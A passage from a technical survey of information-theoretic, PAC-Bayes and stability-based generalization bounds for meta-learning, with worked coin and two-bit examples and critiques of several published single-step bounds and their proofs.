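A second version replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their equal mixture. This divergence never exceeds ln 2, so the bound is always finite. But when it equals ln 2, the environment-level part of the bound is at least 1.18, which again gives no information about a loss between 0 and 1. The bounds explain why a gap can remain for individual tasks, but they give little information about its size unless the tasks are very similar.

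In a simulation, Jose and Simeone use biased regularisation for linear regression, with four training tasks of six examples each. As they make the tasks differ more from one another, the average absolute gap rises but the ordinary average gap hardly changes.

### When new tasks come from elsewhere

A developer may train a health app on one population and release it to another. Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, call the first environment the source and the second the target. If all training tasks come from the source, the environment-level part becomes

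average over i of √(2σ² · [D + I(U; Z_i)])

where D is the KL divergence from a source data set to a target data set. As N and m grow, the information terms can fall to zero, but D remains.

The gap can also remain with unlimited data. The coins with μ = 0.5 or 0.9 had a meta-training loss of 0.18 with α = 0.5, equal numbers of both kinds, and unlimited coins and tosses. If these coins are the source and nine in ten target coins have μ = 0.5, the kind with the higher loss, the new-task loss is 0.244. The gap is then 0.064, and more data cannot remove it. The bound is much larger, at 0.51. D would be only 0.05 nats with a single toss per coin, but it rises to 0.51 nats with unlimited tosses because each data set then identifies its coin's kind.

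Because of the direction of the divergence, the bound can also be weaker for a training plan that looks safer. Suppose data from children and adults never look alike. If the developer trains the app only on adults and releases it to equal numbers of adults and children, D is ln 2. If the developer trains it on both groups and releases it only to adults, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, because the source contains data that have zero probability under the target.

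If some training tasks come from the target environment, the meta-learner can weight them differently from the source tasks. Jose and colleagues multiply the source part of the bound, including D, by the weight on the source. Suppose U is a weighted average in the normal example, with 90 source tasks, 10 target tasks and the same variances in both environments. If D is 0.02, the environment-level part of the bound is 0.113 with all the weight on the source, 0.162 with all of it on the target, and 0.105 with a source weight of 0.85. If D is 0.51, the bound is lowest when the source tasks get no weight.

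Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, also derives a bound with a mismatch term that more data cannot remove. Liu reaches this conclusion by treating all the examples in an environment as independent draws from one distribution. But Liu's general formula divides the divergence between data sets by m. For the two kinds of coin, that divergence never exceeds 0.51 nats, so the mismatch term would vanish as m grows, even though the gap of 0.064 remains.

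To avoid the permanent mismatch term, Liu gives a separate bound for training on a broad environment and testing on a narrow part of it. This bound compares the base learner's training losses on paired data sets, so it does not cover the loss on fresh examples. It sums contributions from all N tasks but divides only by the number of tasks of the target kind. Adding unrelated tasks can therefore make the bound worse, unless they improve U enough to reduce the information terms.

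## Guessing which tasks and examples were used for training

The mutual information bounds can be infinite when a deterministic learner trains on continuous data. In 2020, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou avoided this problem for single tasks by imagining an observer who sees twice as many examples as the learner uses, but does not know which half the learner trained on. The learner's output can then reveal only the answers to a fixed number of yes-or-no questions. Rezazadeh and colleagues extended this idea to meta-learning.

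### The doubled sample

We draw 2N tasks with 2m examples each, then arrange the tasks in N pairs and each task's examples in m pairs. For each pair of tasks, a fair coin flip chooses which one the meta-learner observes. Further flips choose one example from each pair for fitting W.

The table shows one possible outcome for N = 2 and m = 3. Tasks A and B form one pair, and C and D the other. Within each task, example 1 is paired with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6.

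| Task | Does the meta-learner observe it? | Examples used to fit W | Examples held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 1, 5, 6 | 4, 2, 3 |
| B | yes | 4, 2, 6 | 1, 5, 3 |
| C | yes | 1, 2, 6 | 4, 5, 3 |
| D | no | 4, 5, 3 | 1, 2, 6 |

The meta-learner trains on six of the 24 examples, three from B and three from C. These six have the same distribution as a data set collected in the ordinary way, so the resulting bound applies to ordinary training. The other 18 examples exist only for the proof, so nobody has to collect them.

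The table also contains the four losses from the first section. For example, the meta-training loss uses the fitted examples of B and C, and the new-task loss uses the held-back examples of A and D.

Before the flips, the two members of each pair are interchangeable. If the outputs U and W contain no information about the flips, the expected loss is the same on both members and the gap is zero. A gap can arise only if the learner does better on the data it trained on, and an observer could use that difference to guess the flips.

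### A bound that is always finite

The conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) is the mutual information between A and B when C is known, averaged over the values of C. For losses between 0 and 1, Rezazadeh and colleagues prove that

total gap ≤ √(2·I(U; all flips | doubled sample)/N) + average over i of √(2·I(W; example flips for task i | doubled sample)/m)

The first term bounds the environment-level gap, and the second bounds the within-task gap. As in Jose and Simeone's bound, the auxiliary loss is the training loss on a new task.

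The proof again compares real pairs with independent pairs, but with flips in place of data. For a fixed doubled sample and model, each of the m pairs of examples has a difference in loss, equal to the loss on the held-back example minus the loss on the fitted one. This difference lies between −1 and 1, and reversing the flip reverses its sign. When the flips are drawn independently of the model, the average difference therefore has mean zero and is 1/m-sub-Gaussian, which gives the second term. The same argument with N pairs of data sets gives the first term. If U is fixed in advance and there is only one task, the first term vanishes and Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound remains.

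The mutual information between the output and one flip is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the observer gives the true result after and before seeing the output. The probability before is ½, and even an output that reveals the result can only double it to 1. For n independent flips, the maximum is n ln 2.

Rezazadeh and colleagues use the same example flips for both tasks in a pair, so there are N + Nm flips in total. Their bound is therefore never more than

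√(2 ln 2)·(√(1 + m) + 1)

This is finite, but it equals 4.1 for m = 5, far above the largest possible loss.

The coin predictor with normally distributed data reaches this maximum. Each set of flips gives a different average U, so an observer who has the doubled sample can work out all the flips from U. The bound is then 4.1 for every N. Taking one flip at a time does not lower the bound, since the observer can still work out each flip. The older bound, which took one task's data at a time, had an environment-level part of only 0.16 at N = 10. It was smaller because the other tasks' data acted as noise, which disappears when the observer can see those data.

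### The coin example

With ordinary coins, many sets of flips lead to the same U, so less information leaks. In the example with ten kinds of coin, from the section on the coin predictor, Rezazadeh and colleagues' bound was more accurate than either of Jose and Simeone's.

This ranking does not hold for the coins with μ = 0.3 or 0.7. With N = 10 and m = 5, U contains 2.9 nats of information about the training data, of which about 2.7 concern the flips. The environment-level part of the new bound is therefore 0.73, compared with 0.38 for the older bound that uses all the data together.

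The new bound is looser here because its constant is larger. For losses between 0 and 1, the factor under the square root is 2, compared with 2σ² = ½ in the older bound. The environment-level part is therefore smaller only if conditioning on the doubled sample removes more than three quarters of the information. Rezazadeh and colleagues do not list the values of μ for their ten kinds of coin or the σ² they used for the older bounds, and either could explain the different ranking.

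### From outputs to losses

A model can reveal its training data in ways that don't affect its predictions. Suppose the photo-album software stores the file names of its training pictures in a part of the model that it never uses for predictions. An observer who reads the model learns every example flip, so the within-task part of the bound takes its largest value, √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, even though the file names don't change the loss on any picture.

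Hellström and Durisi therefore measure only what the losses reveal. Take two paired tasks, and write L_env for the two losses on corresponding training examples, one from each task. Then take the task that the meta-learner did not observe, and write L_task for the two losses on one of its pairs of examples. Their two-step bound is

|total gap| ≤ average of √(2·I(L_env; task flip)) + average of √(2·I(L_task; example flip))

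The information is calculated separately for each doubled sample, and the averages run over samples as well as pairs. The observer also knows the example flip in the first term and the task flip in the second.

The bound is never looser than the one based on outputs, because the losses are calculated from the outputs. It also removes the factor √(1 + m) from the maximum. In the environment-level term, the observer already knows the example flips and has to guess only the task flips. Each term is at most 1.18, whatever N and m are.

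In classification, a loss is either 0 or 1, so it hides most details of the model. With continuous losses, the improvement can be much smaller. In the normal version of the coin predictor, an observer with the doubled sample can usually work out W from a single squared error below the cap, and then use W to work out all the flips that affected it.

When the meta-training loss is small, Hellström and Durisi also have a tighter bound that uses kl, the divergence between two coins from the PAC-Bayes section. For the environment-level step, it is

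kl(c | (b + c)/2) ≤ average information about the task flip

where c is the meta-training loss and b the training loss on a new task. If c is zero and the average information is 0.05 nats, then b is at most 0.098, compared with 0.32 under the square-root bound. A second application of the same inequality leads from b to the new-task loss.

### Why the auxiliary loss separates U from W

Both steps involve the training loss on a new task. We can see why this matters with a shared feature map h and a classifier f on top of it, as in the section on shared representations.

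In the within-task step, h was chosen without the new task's data, so the features of all 2m examples are fixed before the example flips. The flips can affect the predictions only through f. The number of possible sets of predictions depends only on the family F, however rich H is.

The VC dimension d_F is the largest number of points that F can label in every possible way. If 2m is greater than d_F, then F can label 2m points in at most (2em/d_F)^d_F ways. The information in the losses is at most the natural logarithm of this number. Linear classifiers on two features have d_F = 3, so with m = 100 they can produce at most about 6 million labellings. The information is then at most 15.6 nats, compared with the 69 nats in 100 flips, and the within-task part of the bound is at most 0.56. With m = 10, counting labellings gives a limit of 8.7 nats, which is no improvement on the 6.9 nats in ten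 flips.

If the auxiliary loss were the test loss on observed tasks, the example flips would affect h as well as f, so the count would have to cover combinations of the two.

In the environment-level step, the example flips are known, and only h can carry information about the task flips. If h takes K possible values and H has Natarajan dimension d_H (an extension of the VC dimension to more than two values), the result is

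|total gap| ≤ √((2d_H/N)·ln(eK(K − 1)Nm/d_H)) + √((2d_F/m)·ln(2em/d_F))

The first term contains only the complexity of H, and the second only that of F. Hellström and Durisi write N instead of Nm in the first logarithm because they count the values of h on one training example from each task. But the base learner uses the features of all m examples to choose f, so its prediction on one example also depends on the others. Correcting N to Nm adds only a logarithm of m.

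Hellström and Durisi also prove a high-probability version. With N = 100, m = 10 and δ = 0.1, its penalty is at least 0.51 even if the losses contain no information about the flips. For fixed N, the penalty grows slowly with m because the proof applies a union bound over the m examples. Their alternative avoids this explicit growth by measuring all the training losses together, but makes the information term larger.

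### The difference between two losses

Hellström and Durisi's information terms still depend on the doubled sample, which makes the flips easier to guess. Suppose one picture in a pair is blurred and the other is clear. If the software recognises both, an observer who can see the pictures will suspect that it trained on the blurred one, but an observer who sees only that both losses are zero doesn't have that clue.

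Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Sharper Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning*, hide the doubled sample from the observer and reduce the losses to a single number. They pair the loss on a training example from an observed task with the loss on a held-back example from a new task. The example flip determines which of the two comes first. Let Δ be the first loss minus the second. Then

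|total gap| ≤ average over pairs of √(2·I(Δ; example flip))

This is a single-step bound.

In the invented example from the first section, the error rate is 10 per cent on training examples and 27 per cent on fresh examples of new tasks. Suppose the two kinds of error are independent. Then only the fresh example is wrong in 24.3 per cent of pairs, and only the training example is wrong in 7.3 per cent. In the remaining pairs, Δ is zero and gives no information about the flip. When exactly one example is wrong, guessing that it is the fresh one is right 77 per cent of the time. Averaged over all pairs, Δ gives 0.048 nats of information about the flip, so the bound is 0.31, compared with a true gap of 0.17.

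If the classifier makes no mistakes on its training data, every error gives away the flip completely, and a pair without an error reveals nothing. The information is then the new-task loss times ln 2. Wen and colleagues turn this into an exact formula:

new-task loss = average of I(Δ; example flip)/ln 2

For a new-task loss of 0.05, this bound gives 0.05, while the square-root bound gives 0.26. A related bound covers any loss between 0 and 1 and gives about 0.10 here. Another replaces the meta-training loss with a measure of how much the training losses vary, so it also applies when the training errors are not zero.

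### Estimating the bound for neural networks

A neural network may have millions of weights, so estimating how much information they contain about the data is infeasible in practice. With 0–1 loss, however, Δ can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the flip has two outcomes, so the calculation needs only six counts for each pair of losses, regardless of the network's size.

To get the counts, Wen and colleagues draw a doubled sample, flip the coins, train the learner and record the losses. They repeat this with several doubled samples and several sets of flips for each. The frequencies of the six combinations give an estimate of the mutual information.

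This estimate tends to be too high when there are few runs. If the true information is zero and both signs of Δ occur regularly, chance differences between the counts would still give an average bound of about 0.13 with 100 runs for each pair. Averaging over more pairs does not remove this error, because the square root of each estimate is positive.

The estimate also requires losses on fresh examples of new tasks, and these losses already give the gap. In the example above, the gap is 0.243 − 0.073. A developer therefore cannot use the bound to predict how well a learner will do on new tasks without first testing it on some, but can use it to see how closely the gap follows the information in the losses.

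### The experiments

Wen and colleagues used 0–1 loss in all their experiments and treated each class as a task.

| Data | Model | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters with a standard deviation of 0.25 | Four-layer network | Not specified |
| MNIST digits | Neural network | Adam, or gradient steps with added noise |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Pretrained ResNet-50 | Stochastic gradient descent, with or without added noise |

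On the artificial data, they varied both N and m and plotted the measured gaps and bounds as curves, without a table of values. The gaps and bounds fall as the total number of training examples, Nm, rises. The bounds designed for small or nearly constant training losses are closest to the measured gap, and the square-root bound is looser. On the image data, their square-root and kl bounds are closer to the gap than Hellström and Durisi's.

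Wen and colleagues credit this improvement to using fewer flips, N + m in total, because every task shares the same m example flips. But sharing flips cannot affect the bound based on Δ, because once the doubled sample is hidden, the distribution of one pair of losses and its flip is the same whether or not other tasks share that flip. Any improvement in this bound must come from hiding the sample and using only the difference between the losses.

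The experiments are also weak evidence about few-shot learning. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so a doubled sample without repeated classes allows at most five training tasks. If a task contains only one class, every example in it has the same correct label. In a typical few-shot image task, the base learner must distinguish several new classes using a few pictures of each, which is a different and usually harder problem.

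## Can more examples per task replace more tasks?

Suppose the makers of the photo album can pay for 10,000 labelled pictures. They could label 100 pictures of each of 100 people, or 10,000 pictures of one person. With N people and m pictures of each, a two-step bound of order 1/√N + 1/√m is smaller for the first plan, because when N = 1 the first term doesn't shrink however many pictures are labelled. Three papers give single-step bounds of order 1/√(Nm), which depend only on the total number of pictures and so are the same for both plans. These single-step bounds are false as stated for new tasks drawn at random from an environment.

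### The theorems

Chen, Shui and Marchand treat U and the N fitted models as one output, and all Nm examples as one sample. Their bound for joint training is

|total gap| ≤ √(2σ² · I(U, W₁, …, W_N; all data)/(Nm))

where σ² is the sub-Gaussian constant for the loss on one example of a random task.

Besides their two-step bound, Hellström and Durisi use the doubled sample to derive a single-step bound for losses between 0 and 1:

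|total gap| ≤ √(2 · I(all fitted models; all flips | doubled sample)/(Nm))

In *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization*, Wen and colleagues extend both results to random subsets of the tasks and examples. They give the rate as 1/√(Nm), or 1/(Nm) if the meta-training loss is zero.

These rates are nominal because the information also changes with N and m. The N fitted models usually carry about N times as much information as one, so dividing by Nm leaves a term of order 1/m. Chen, Shui and Marchand point out that this term remains when N grows and m is fixed. But their bound also divides the information in U by Nm, so its environment-level part vanishes as m grows, even with a single observed task.

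They defend this by arguing that a learner hardly needs U for a new task with enough examples. As the coin example showed, that is true only if the base learner relies on U less and less as m grows, and their theorem does not require this.

### One task and two bits

Each input is two fair random bits. The label is the first bit in half of all tasks and the second bit in the other half. U selects one of the two bits, and the base learner sees only that bit and the label. There are four possible rules for predicting the label from one bit, and the base learner picks the one that makes the fewest training errors.

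U acts here like the feature map that captured hairline but not eye shape.

The meta-learner observes one task with m = 1,000 examples and selects the bit with the lower training loss. If the label is the first bit, the meta-learner selects that bit and the base learner copies it without error, so the meta-training loss is zero.

A new task has the same type half the time, and the base learner then solves it. Otherwise the visible bit is unrelated to the label, and every rule is wrong on half of fresh examples. The new-task loss is therefore ¼, apart from a negligible chance that the examples fail to identify the right rule. More examples cannot reduce the loss below ¼, because the base learner has no access to the bit that determines the label in tasks of the other type.

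On a new task of the wrong type, the training loss is about 0.48, slightly below ½ because the base learner fits some noise. The training loss on a random new task is therefore 0.241. This gives an environment-level gap of 0.241 and a within-task gap of 0.009.

The pair (U, W) has at most eight possible values, so it carries at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats, of information. With σ = ½, Chen, Shui and Marchand's bound is at most √(½ · 2.08/1,000), or 0.032. Hellström and Durisi's bound involves two fitted models, one for each task in the pair. Together with U, they have at most 32 possible values, so the bound is at most 0.083.

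In Jose and Simeone's two-step bound, U carries ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information about the data, so the environment-level part is √(½ · 0.693/1), or about 0.59. The within-task part adds at most 0.032.

| Joint training, N = 1 and m = 1,000 | Value |
|---|---|
| True gap | 0.25 |
| Chen, Shui and Marchand | at most 0.032 |
| Hellström and Durisi, all flips together | at most 0.083 |
| Jose and Simeone | at most 0.62 |

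The first two bounds are below the true gap, so they are false. Jose and Simeone's is loose but valid.

Hellström and Durisi also derive a bound of order 1/(Nm) for a shared feature map when the meta-training loss is zero. In this example, the feature map picks one of two bits, so d_H = 1, and the predictors are the four rules on one bit, so d_F = 2. The bound on the new-task loss is 0.16, which is below the true loss of 0.25.

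Their high-probability version has the same problem. With δ = 0.05, the bound should fail in at most 5 per cent of draws. But it is at most 0.16 in more than 99 per cent of draws, while the gap is about 0.5 whenever the two paired tasks have different types, which happens half the time.

### What more tasks do

With N observed tasks, the meta-learner picks the bit that suits most of them. The meta-training loss is then about half the fraction of tasks that the bit doesn't suit, while the loss on new tasks stays at ¼. The table assumes unlimited examples per task.

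| N | True gap | Jose and Simeone's bound | Bounds of order 1/√(Nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.062 | at most 0.19 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.020 | at most 0.059 | 0 |

The gap is roughly 0.2/√N, so the 1/√N in the two-step bound describes a real effect. With 10,000 examples in total, the gap is 0.25 when they all belong to one task and about 0.046 when they are split evenly across 100 tasks.

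More tasks do not lower the new-task loss in this environment, because neither bit is a better predictor than the other. They only make the meta-training loss a more accurate estimate of the new-task loss. If the first bit is the label in three quarters of tasks, more tasks also improve the predictor. The new-task loss then falls from 0.19 with one observed task to 0.13 with 11, whereas extra examples of the one task would leave it at 0.19.

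### Examples that share a task are not independent

Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) note in *Generalization Bounds* that many proofs in this field share a modular structure. Xu and Raginsky's proof has two parts. The first moves from real to independent pairs of output and data, and the second bounds how much the average loss varies over independent pairs.

The second part of Chen, Shui and Marchand's joint-training proof fails. They state that if the loss on one example is σ²-sub-Gaussian, the average over all Nm examples is σ²/(Nm)-sub-Gaussian. This does not follow, because examples of the same task all depend on which task was drawn, so they are not independent draws from the environment.

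The two-bit environment shows the size of the error. When the model that copies the first bit is tested on 1,000 examples of one independently drawn task, its average loss is 0 or about ½, depending on the type of the task. The variance of this average is about 1/16, or 0.0625. A σ²-sub-Gaussian quantity has variance at most σ², so the proof requires a variance of at most 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025, which is about 1/250 of the true value.

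In general, for a fixed model, the variance of the average loss is

(variance of the true loss between tasks)/N + (average variance within a task)/(Nm)

Only the second term contains m. The variance of the average of the coins' D values had the same formula, (V + e/m)/N.

The proof contains a second error, which does not affect the two-bit example. For a new task, the base learner should train on that task's examples before being tested. The proof instead tests the model fitted to an old task and equates its loss with the new-task loss. Both losses happen to be ¼ for the two-bit learner, but they can differ. Suppose each task is a coin with two heads or two tails, and the base learner copies the observed tosses. A model fitted to an old coin has a loss of ½ on a new coin, while a model refitted to the new coin has a loss of zero.

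Chen, Shui and Marchand also say that their bound becomes similar to Amit and Meir's if a fixed prior replaces the unknown average distribution of the outputs. But the environment-level penalty in Amit and Meir's PAC-Bayes bound is divided by N − 1 and does not shrink with m, and without this feature the bound would not remain valid with few tasks.

Chen, Shui and Marchand's experiments would not have exposed the problem, because they use many tasks with few examples each. Errors in the environment-level term matter most when there are few tasks and many examples per task. One experiment uses 20,000 artificial tasks with 16 examples each. The other forms tasks from any five of 1,200 handwritten characters, with 16 examples of each character, or 80 per task.

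The proof in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* repeats the mistaken variance step. Wen and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that U is independent of the data distribution, but they still treat the average loss as if it came from Nm independent examples.

### The split version

For split training, Chen, Shui and Marchand use the information that the query sets add once the support sets are known:

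|total gap| ≤ √(2σ² · I(U, W₁, …, W_N; query sets | support sets)/(N·m_query))

Suppose the meta-learner in the two-bit example splits its 1,000 examples equally between a support set and a query set. It fits a rule for each bit on the support set and selects the bit with the lower query loss. The 500 support examples almost certainly include one where the two bits differ, and its label reveals the task's type. Anyone who knows the support set can then predict both U and W, so the query set adds almost no information and the bound is almost zero. The query loss is zero and the new-task loss is ¼, so the gap is still 0.25, while Jose and Simeone's split-training bound is 0.59.

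The proof treats the support and query sets of a task as independent. They are independent given the task, but the bound conditions only on the support set. For example, if the support examples show that the label is the first bit, the label will also be the first bit in the query examples.

Conditioning on the support set also makes the information term compare the actual query set with another query set that could have followed the same support set. In the two-bit example, that second query set comes from a task of the same type, so the comparison covers only fresh examples of the observed task, on which the learner has no gap. It does not measure what happens when the type changes.

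### Counting one task flip a thousand times

Hellström and Durisi make a different mistake, and it is easier to repair. They first prove a valid single-step bound that considers one pair of examples at a time. Write T_i for the task flip in pair i, E_ij for the flips that choose between the j-th pair of examples in each of its two tasks, and L_ij for the four losses on those examples. With the doubled sample given,

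|total gap| ≤ average over i and j of √(2 · I(L_ij; T_i, E_ij))

The average also runs over doubled samples. To get the bound with Nm in the denominator, the proof replaces L_ij with the array L of all losses, which can only increase the information. It then sums the information about the flips over all i and j, and replaces this sum with I(L; all flips).

This last replacement requires the groups of flips to be independent. If A and B are independent, then I(L;A) + I(L;B) is at most I(L;A,B). But the groups (T_i, E_i1), (T_i, E_i2) and so on all contain the same task flip T_i, so the sum includes the information about T_i m times, while I(L; all flips) includes it only once.

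In the two-bit example, the paired tasks have different types half the time. When they do, the losses reveal the task flip, because errors occur only on the task that the meta-learner did not observe. Averaged over doubled samples, the losses therefore give ½ · ln 2, or 0.35 nats, of information about the task flip. With m = 1,000, the sum counts this information 1,000 times, so the sum is at least 347 nats. But the losses give at most 1.04 nats about all the flips together, because beyond the task flip they reveal only which of four rules the base learner fitted to the unobserved task.

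To repair the step, we split each term by the chain rule for mutual information:

I(L; T_i, E_ij) = I(L; T_i) + I(L; E_ij | T_i)

The first part does not depend on j, so summing over j multiplies it by m. The task flips in different pairs are independent, so summing the first part over all i and j gives at most m · I(L; all task flips). The example flips are independent of one another and of the task flips, so the second part sums to at most I(L; all example flips | all task flips). Dividing by Nm gives

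|total gap| ≤ √(2 · [I(L; task flips)/N + I(L; example flips | task flips)/(Nm)])

Both information terms are still conditional on the doubled sample. In the two-bit example, the first is 0.35 nats and the second is at most 0.69 nats. The repaired bound is 0.83, compared with 0.046 for the unrepaired version with the same losses.

The repaired bound has one square root where the two-step bound has two, but it does not have a product rate. Its second information term can grow in proportion to N because each task has its own fitted model. When the information per task stays bounded, the bound is of order √(1/N + 1/m).

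For a shared feature map, the same correction means dividing the complexity of H by N and the complexity of F by m. Maurer and colleagues proved this rate for random tasks. Hellström and Durisi present their single-step result as matching the product rate of Tripuraneni and colleagues. That rate depends on a task diversity condition, which Hellström and Durisi omit for a random new task but include when they consider the loss on a specified new task.

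Using fewer flips does not restore the product rate. In the version by Wen and colleagues, where all tasks share the same m example flips, each task flip appears in m terms and each example flip in N terms. Repeating the calculation gives

√(2 · [I(L; task flips)/N + I(L; example flips | task flips)/m])

The second information term now concerns only m flips, so there is no reason to divide it by N.

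### Why the single-example bounds do not vanish

Several bounds in these papers begin with 1/(Nm) times a sum over all tasks and examples. The sum has Nm terms, so this is an average, which shrinks only if the typical term shrinks.

In the two-bit example, the terms do not shrink as m grows. One version of Wen and colleagues' bound for the observed task uses the information that (U, W) carries about one example at a time. If the two bits of an example differ, its label reveals the type of the task and therefore U. This happens half the time, so each example shares 0.35 nats with (U, W), and the bound is √(½ · 0.35), or 0.42, for any large m. In the version that uses the information about all 1,000 examples together, that information is at most 2.08 nats and is divided by 1,000, so the bound is at most 0.032.

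Wen and colleagues argue that the single-example version is always the tightest. But their proof again assumes that different examples of a task are independent. Here the examples all reveal the same fact, so the total information divided by 1,000 is far less than the information about a typical example.

Their bound based on the difference between two losses also holds. The training loss is always zero, and the loss on a new task is 1 a quarter of the time. Each error reveals the flip, so the information is ¼ · ln 2, or 0.17 nats, which makes the square-root bound 0.59. The exact formula for learners without training errors divides 0.17 by ln 2 and gives the true new-task loss of 0.25. Wen and colleagues describe this formula as a bound of order 1/(Nm), but here its value stays at 0.25 however large m becomes.

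Measuring one example at a time does not fix every proof. The bound of 0.42 still relies on the model fitted to the old task and can fail for other learners. Suppose each picture has a file number that is odd or even at random. The meta-learner observes one task and stores in U whether the number of odd file numbers in that task's data set is odd or even. The base learner counts the odd file numbers in its own data set and outputs a perfect model if the count has the parity stored in U, and a model that is always wrong otherwise.

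The two parities always match on the observed task, so the meta-training loss is zero. They match on only half of all new tasks, so the new-task loss is ½. With at least two examples per task, a single example gives no information about the parity of the whole set, and W is always the perfect model, so the single-example information and the bound are both zero.

This learner is impractical, but the theorem is supposed to cover it. Hellström and Durisi's single-example bound avoids this failure because it includes the losses on both paired tasks after the base learner has trained on each. The errors on the unobserved task help reveal the task flip. Jose and Simeone's bound also holds, since U carries ln 2 nats of information about the whole data set, which makes the bound 0.59.

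### When the tasks are fixed

A rate with Nm in the denominator can be correct if future tasks are the ones already observed. Suppose the makers of the photo album sell software only to the N people whose pictures they have labelled. They then need to know only how well the fitted models work on new pictures of those people.

Once the tasks are fixed, all Nm examples are independent, even though they come from different distributions. The variance between tasks disappears from the calculation. For losses between 0 and 1, the argument that failed for new tasks then gives

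|test loss on observed tasks − meta-training loss| ≤ √(I(U, W₁, …, W_N; all data | tasks)/(2Nm))

This bounds the within-task gap when the error is divided using the test loss on observed tasks. The bound holds for the two-bit learner, whose choices depend only on the type of the observed task. Given the task, the examples add almost no information, and the loss on fresh examples is zero.

The chain rule splits the information in this bound into a part for U and a part for the N fitted models. The part for U is divided by Nm, so examples from all tasks help reduce its contribution. The part for the fitted models is a sum over N tasks, so dividing it by Nm leaves a term of order 1/m. With 100 people, the makers can learn common facial features from all the pictures together, but they still need enough pictures of each person to fit the last layer.

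A product rate can also apply when each new task is chosen at random from the N observed tasks. It is not enough for the training set to contain every type of task. Ten tasks from the two-bit environment include both types 99.8 per cent of the time, but the gap is still 0.062 with unlimited examples per task, because U is biased towards whichever type happened to be more common among the ten.

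## Gradient-based few-shot learners: stability, splitting and measured gaps

Many few-shot systems learn a starting point for training. U is then a full set of neural network weights, and the base learner is ordinary gradient descent, which takes a few steps from U on the new task's examples to reach W. MAML, the best-known method of this kind, uses split training, while Reptile uses joint training.

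### MAML and Reptile in steps

Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, describe MAML as a loop:

1. Draw a few of the N training tasks, with a support batch and a query batch from each.
2. For each task, start at U and take one gradient step on the support batch: W = U − a · (gradient of the support loss at U), where a is the step size.
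3. Compute the loss of W on the query batch.
4. Move U slightly in the direction that lowers the average query loss fastest.

The last step requires the derivative of the query loss with respect to U rather than W. By the chain rule, this is the query gradient at W multiplied by I − aH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss. This factor measures how much a change in U affects the result of the gradient step, W. First-order MAML omits it to save computation.

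Reptile has no query set. It starts from the shared initialisation U, takes several gradient steps on one task's examples to reach weights W, moves U a small part of the way towards W, and goes on to the next task. Al-Shedivat, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning*, treat it as minimising the joint-training loss.

The coin predictor is a special case of both methods. The average squared error of a prediction w has gradient 2(w − D), so one step of size a from U gives W = (1 − 2a)U + 2aD, which is the earlier formula with α = 2a. After k steps, α = 1 − (1 − 2a)^k. With a = 0.25, α is 0.5 after one step, and the weight on U falls to 3 per cent after five. Reptile converges when the fitted predictions average to U, which makes U the average of the D values, as in joint training. The earlier comparison, with ten coins tossed ten times each, therefore compared Reptile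 with MAML. MAML had the smaller gap but the larger loss on new tasks.

Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning* (2020), give a practical reason for holding out a query set. If the base learner trains to a minimum of the support loss, the gradient of that loss at the trained weights W is zero, so scoring W on the same examples gives the meta-learner no direction for updating the initialisation U. Reptile avoids this problem by using the distance from U to W instead of a gradient at W.

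### Removing one example or one task

*Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning* (Maurer, 2005) extended stability bounds to meta-learning using two constants, β and β′. Removing one of a task's m examples changes the fitted model's loss on any example by at most β. Removing one task's data set changes the base learner's training loss on any data set by at most β′.

For the coins, removing a toss changes D by at most 1/m and W by at most α/m, so the squared error changes by at most 2α/m. Removing a coin changes U by at most 1/N and the training loss by at most 2(1 − α)²/N. Hence

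β = 2α/m and β′ = 2(1 − α)²/N

The exact gaps under joint training were 2αe/m and 2(1 − α)²S/N, which equal e·β and S·β′. The stability constants β and β′ therefore depend on N, m and α as the gaps do, and overstate the gaps only because they have 1 in place of the variances e and S, which are at most ¼.

A training example differs from a fresh one only in that the learner was trained on it. If we swap the two and retrain, the loss changes by at most the stability constant for replacement, so the average gap cannot exceed that constant. (For the coins, replacement has the same constants as removal.) The same argument works for whole data sets.

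A guarantee for a single run costs more. For losses between 0 and M, Maurer's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

total gap ≤ 2β′ + (4Nβ′ + M)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) + 2β

This two-step bound uses the training loss on a new task as its auxiliary loss. It is useful only if β′ shrinks faster than 1/√N, because of the factor N in the brackets. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.66 for ten coins tossed five times each. For 1,000 coins it is 0.52, of which 0.4 is the within-task part 2β.

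Farid and Majumdar (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, use stability only for the base learner and a PAC-Bayes bound for the meta-learner. With each task's data set treated as one data point and U as the model, McAllester's bound limits the environment-level gap by √([K_env + ln(N/δ)]/(2(N − 1))), and stability limits the within-task gap by a constant of order β. Amit and Meir had to measure the within-task gap on observed tasks, but a stability constant holds for every data set, including those from unseen tasks, so K_env no longer appears in the within-task part. The base learner can also be ordinary gradient descent, without a probability distribution over the weights of each fitted model. The resulting rate is 1/√N + 1/m, which Guan, Liu and Lu, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Modern Meta Learning Algorithms*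 (2022), rank as the tightest in the PAC-Bayes family.

### Does the support set's size matter?

Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that the term 2β disappears from Maurer's bound under split training, because the query score is then an unbiased estimate for a new task. They also show that β′ is of order 1/N when the meta-learner updates U one task at a time and the loss is Lipschitz and smooth, meaning that neither the loss nor its gradient changes too quickly. The resulting bound is of order 1/√N and does not contain m.

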